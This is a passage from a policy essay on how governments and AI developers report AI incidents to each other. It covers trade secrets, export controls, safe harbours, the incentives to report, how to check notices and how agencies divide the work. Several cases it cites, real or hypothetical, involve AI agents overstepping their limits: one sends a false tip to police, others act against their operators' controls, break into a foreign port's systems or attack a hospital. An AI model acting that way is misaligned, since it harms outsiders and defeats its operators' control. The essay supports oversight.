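The United States has moved quickly since these studies collected their data. In October 2026, the White House told developers to disclose incidents but set no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance, according to Hoefer. It covers any significant action that an AI agent takes without instructions and in breach of its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also defines near misses and gives companies a way to report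 them.

A company cannot use a channel to report an incident it does not know about. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay.

Automated monitoring does not catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users and victims, including those outside the developer's home country, therefore also need a way to report incidents.

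### What officials may not repeat

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's method of training a model is a typical example. A US federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison.

Suppose a developer tells its government that one of its AI agents has broken into a foreign port's cargo system. The report gives the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agent used, a way to block it, and an account of the training that probably caused the behaviour. Only the last item is likely to be a trade secret. But an official who is unsure what can be shared will ask a lawyer, and the lawyer may ask the company, while the agent is still in the port's computers. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance,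 with developers as well as ministers, which facts duty officers may share.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property offers a precedent for going further. It protects the secret test data that companies submit to get new medicines and farm chemicals approved, but allows governments to disclose the data where necessary to protect the public. A similar exception in AI laws would let officials disclose even a trade secret if lives depended on it.

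#### Contracts and competition law

A testing company usually promises its client confidentiality, so it may breach its contract if it tells anyone else that the client's model has attacked a foreign hospital. The contract should therefore let the tester alert a named public authority when outsiders are in danger. The developer can limit this exception to events such as a confirmed break-in if it worries that testers will raise false alarms.

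*AI Security Priorities* also names competition law and the fear of lawsuits as barriers. Rival developers who discuss a dangerous capability may reveal their planned release dates, and a regulator might suspect collusion. A 2015 US law protected companies that shared signs of cyberattacks from both competition claims and other lawsuits over the sharing. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so companies cannot rely on such protection unless it is permanent.

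#### Classification and export controls

The benchmarks that the NSA runs under President Trump's June 2026 order are secret because publishing the thresholds for dangerous hacking ability could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations, as Asia Society explains. An American official may therefore know that a model has crossed a threshold but not be allowed to tell a foreign colleague what the threshold is.

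Testers can still share some of what they develop from secret tests. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and Anthropic then developed a program that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear topics, and they are sharing the method with other developers. For individual reports, intelligence agencies use a simpler technique called a tearline. The writer puts a less sensitive version below a line on the page, and only that part goes to the wider group.

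Export controls might make it legally easier for a company to publish a warning than to send it privately to one foreign ministry, although the private message would be safer. American rules can treat giving technical information to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but they generally exempt published information.

Governments have changed export controls before to protect the sharing of security warnings. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict software for breaking into computers. Security researchers complained that the wording would also stop them from warning foreigners about flaws. In 2017 the group exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Controls on AI models need the same exemption, with limits on how much of a model's inner workings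 a warning may describe.

#### Protection for people who report

A candid report states what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that this information helps other developers prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues instead that a company that reported incidents and learned from others' reports can use the record to show a court that it acted reasonably.

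Both can be right, depending on what the report says. A record helps a company that fixed a fault the day it found it, but not one that ignored the fault for months. Companies that ignored faults have the most to hide, so Jeanmarie's argument will not persuade them to report.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some legal consequences. A sensible safe harbour would stop regulators from using the report as evidence but still let them punish misconduct they can prove with other evidence.

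Employees who report AI dangers also need protection. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, urges Congress to strengthen the law for AI whistleblowers. It predicts that voluntary sharing by companies will become less reliable as transparency becomes more expensive. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers to their managers or to American authorities, but not those who warn a foreign government directly, even if the danger is in that country.

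### When the reporter pays and others benefit

Suppose eight states have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. A company in state A discovers that its model can get past a safeguard that all eight use. Reporting this costs A €10 million, because the company loses customers and some countries restrict its products, much as countries banned flights from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant. The report lets all eight states, including A, repair the safeguard, which is worth €3 million to each.

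The benefits add up to €24 million, so the group gains €14 million after A's costs. But A pays €10 million for a benefit of €3 million and is €7 million worse off. If A considers only its own interests, it will stay silent.

A will report an incident only if it expects concealing it to cost more than €7 million. That expected cost is the chance that others discover the concealment multiplied by the penalty they would then impose. The penalty must exceed €35 million if others discover one in five concealed incidents, or €14 million if they discover half.

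No international authority can impose fines like these, but the other states could stop sharing their reports with A. If each of the other seven reports one similar incident a year, their reports are worth €21 million to A. The threat of a year's exclusion would then deter A if the chance of discovery is above one in three.

The threat of exclusion is weakest against the states whose reports matter most. If A hosts nearly all the frontier developers, the other seven states might have only one incident a year to report between them. Exclusion would then cost A only €3 million, and A would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. The United States and China are closest to this position, so other states need to offer them something besides information, or make reporting cheaper.

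#### Four remedies

The table compares four ways to change A's decision. It assumes the €10 million consists of €6 million in lost trade and reputation, €2 million in fines and lawsuits, and €2 million in staff time.

| Remedy | How it works in the example | A's result if it reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | A clearing house removes A's name, which saves €6 million | Loses €1 million | There are so few frontier developers that others may guess |
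| No-penalty reporting | Nobody can use the report against the company, which saves €2 million | Loses €5 million | A careless company may escape punishment |
| Help for the reporter | The other seven each give A help worth €1.5 million | Gains €3.5 million | States with the most accidents get the most help |
| Independent detection | Others discover half of all concealed incidents and impose a penalty of €20 million | Loses €7 million, but concealment would cost €10 million on average | Outsiders need access to private systems |

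Anonymity and no-penalty reporting together leave A €1 million better off, but neither is enough alone. American aviation has combined them since 1976. Pilots and others report safety problems to the space agency NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend people who report their own unintentional violation within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded.

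Gomez and colleagues cite a similar principle in international aviation rules, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. India has chosen the same approach for its planned national database of AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately left out penalties.

Aviation also shows the limits of these remedies. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a dataset of accidents from many countries, cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discourages reporting. It also cites an international finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, because some states lacked investigators or did not follow the rules. AI has no comparable tradition of investigation, so incident reporting will probably work less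 well at first.

The right remedy depends on the message. Anonymous reporting works for near misses, but a government with an AI agent in its power grid needs to know whose agent it is. For urgent notices, practical help is more useful. Other states could send engineers to help contain the incident and promise not to ban the reporting country's products without evidence that they are dangerous. If the help is work rather than money, a state has little reason to be careless to get it.

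### Whether to believe a notice

A state could send a false notice, inventing a flaw to frighten a rival into shutting down a useful system. More often, a notice will be true but selective. A government might report every failure at a foreign-owned laboratory and none at a domestic company it favors.

Recipients should first consider what the sender gains. When a state admits that its own company lost control of an AI agent, the admission is more believable because it harms the state's own interests. Calling a competitor's model dangerous does the sender no harm and may win it customers, so the sender should have to provide evidence, such as a test that others can repeat. Such tests are easiest to repeat on an open-weight model.

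#### What a clean record is worth

A report of "no incidents this year" becomes informative only once outsiders have a reasonable chance of exposing a lie.

Suppose state B thinks there is a 50% chance that state A is hiding incidents, and that if A is, outside investigators have a 50% chance of exposing it each year. B should lower its suspicion to 33% after one year without exposure, and to 11% after three. Without the investigators, B's suspicion would stay at 50% however many clean reports A sent. A state with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to welcome outside investigators.

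#### Estimating what is missing

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* suggests another check: comparing separate records of the same events. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose A reports 20 incidents in a year, independent researchers find 30 in the same country, and 10 appear on both lists. The researchers found half of the incidents A reported. If they also found half of those A did not report, there were 60 incidents altogether, and A reported a third of them.

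The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If A reports only incidents that the news has already covered, and the researchers also rely on the news, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Two nearly identical lists may therefore both omit every incident the press missed.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' risk disclosures to investors, warns that AI incident databases built on media coverage miss unreported events and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A count based on these databases could make the United States look less safe than China simply because the American press reports more incidents.

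Incident counts can also be too high. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), articles about an incident may appear months or years after it happened. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a window of only four days, so it may record one incident several times. Anyone comparing an official notice with such a database needs to check individual cases as well as totals.

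#### Better evidence than the news

The best evidence comes from records of what the AI system did. The American guidance in October asked developers to keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. If A says its agent entered the systems of B's tax office at 14:05 and copied nothing, B can check the relevant part of A's log against its own. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent carried out an action, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.

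Developers' records do not cover every incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for reporting that is independent of developers. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on ordinary machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would see such an attack, so the evidence would have to come from the victims.

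Governments' own use of AI is even harder to check. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to hide which models their diplomats and intelligence services use and how they test those models. Other states should assume that notices will rarely mention failures in this use.

### Divided responsibility and staff turnover

A government that wants to send a warning may still struggle to decide who should send it. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both the American and Chinese governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test frontier models but cannot control their release. American security agencies have more power but less experience with the full range of risks.

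China's foreign ministry represents the country in talks but lacks the rank to direct the ministries and security services that deal with AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country's safety experts abroad, is a network of existing institutions. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not.

Shared responsibility causes delay even when nobody objects. If six agencies must approve a notice, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so on the same day, the chance that all six will is 26% (0.8^6). The pre-approved list of facts avoids this delay if one office can send those facts and inform the other agencies at the same time. The other agencies can still have a say in any fuller report later.

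Egan and colleagues wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead the US government's work on AI risks. But in October 2026, a White House task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design how developers report incidents to the government. A defence official may get quicker answers from the security agencies, but a civilian office should still send the notices abroad.

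Staff changes can abruptly end personal contacts. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations. A foreign institute that had relied on Burns or on those evaluations would have had to find a replacement.

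Contact details should therefore belong to an office rather than a person, and the deputy should be a career official who stays when governments change. Regular exercises would show whether new staff know what to do. Egan and colleagues recommend joint exercises for government and industry, and Qiao and colleagues point to a multinational exercise that the WHO held in April 2026 to test how information moves between countries during an outbreak.

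### The objection that reporting produces only paperwork

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that broad disclosure rules can burden companies without producing much useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Sidhu and colleagues support broader monitoring, but they accept that wider reporting duties create work for companies and officials, and that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

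The usual argument for reporting minor incidents is that they can add up to a large one. If a faulty AI system underpays 200,000 benefit claimants by €5 each, no single loss justifies an investigation, but the total is €1 million. An official who sees only serious cases will miss the fault. The workload is also manageable at present. At two hours per report, one official could read the 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 in less than half a year.

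A broad legal duty would produce far more reports, so Thierer's concern is reasonable. Jeanmarie's proposal partly addresses it by making reporting mandatory only for the gravest events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and keeping reports of near misses voluntary. The two disagree more about whether the law should require companies to report incidents than about which incidents matter.

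Reports are also more informative when they include how much people use a system. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, notes that governments know how safe flying is per mile. Suppose one medical chatbot makes 10 dangerous errors in a million answers and another makes 40 in 20 million. The second makes four times as many errors, but its error rate is one-fifth as high. A recipient who knew only the number of errors would warn hospitals about the second chatbot instead of the first.

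Someone must also read and combine the reports from different developers, but Schwab and colleagues found no body with this task in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. A government that will not pay for analysts should ask for fewer reports.
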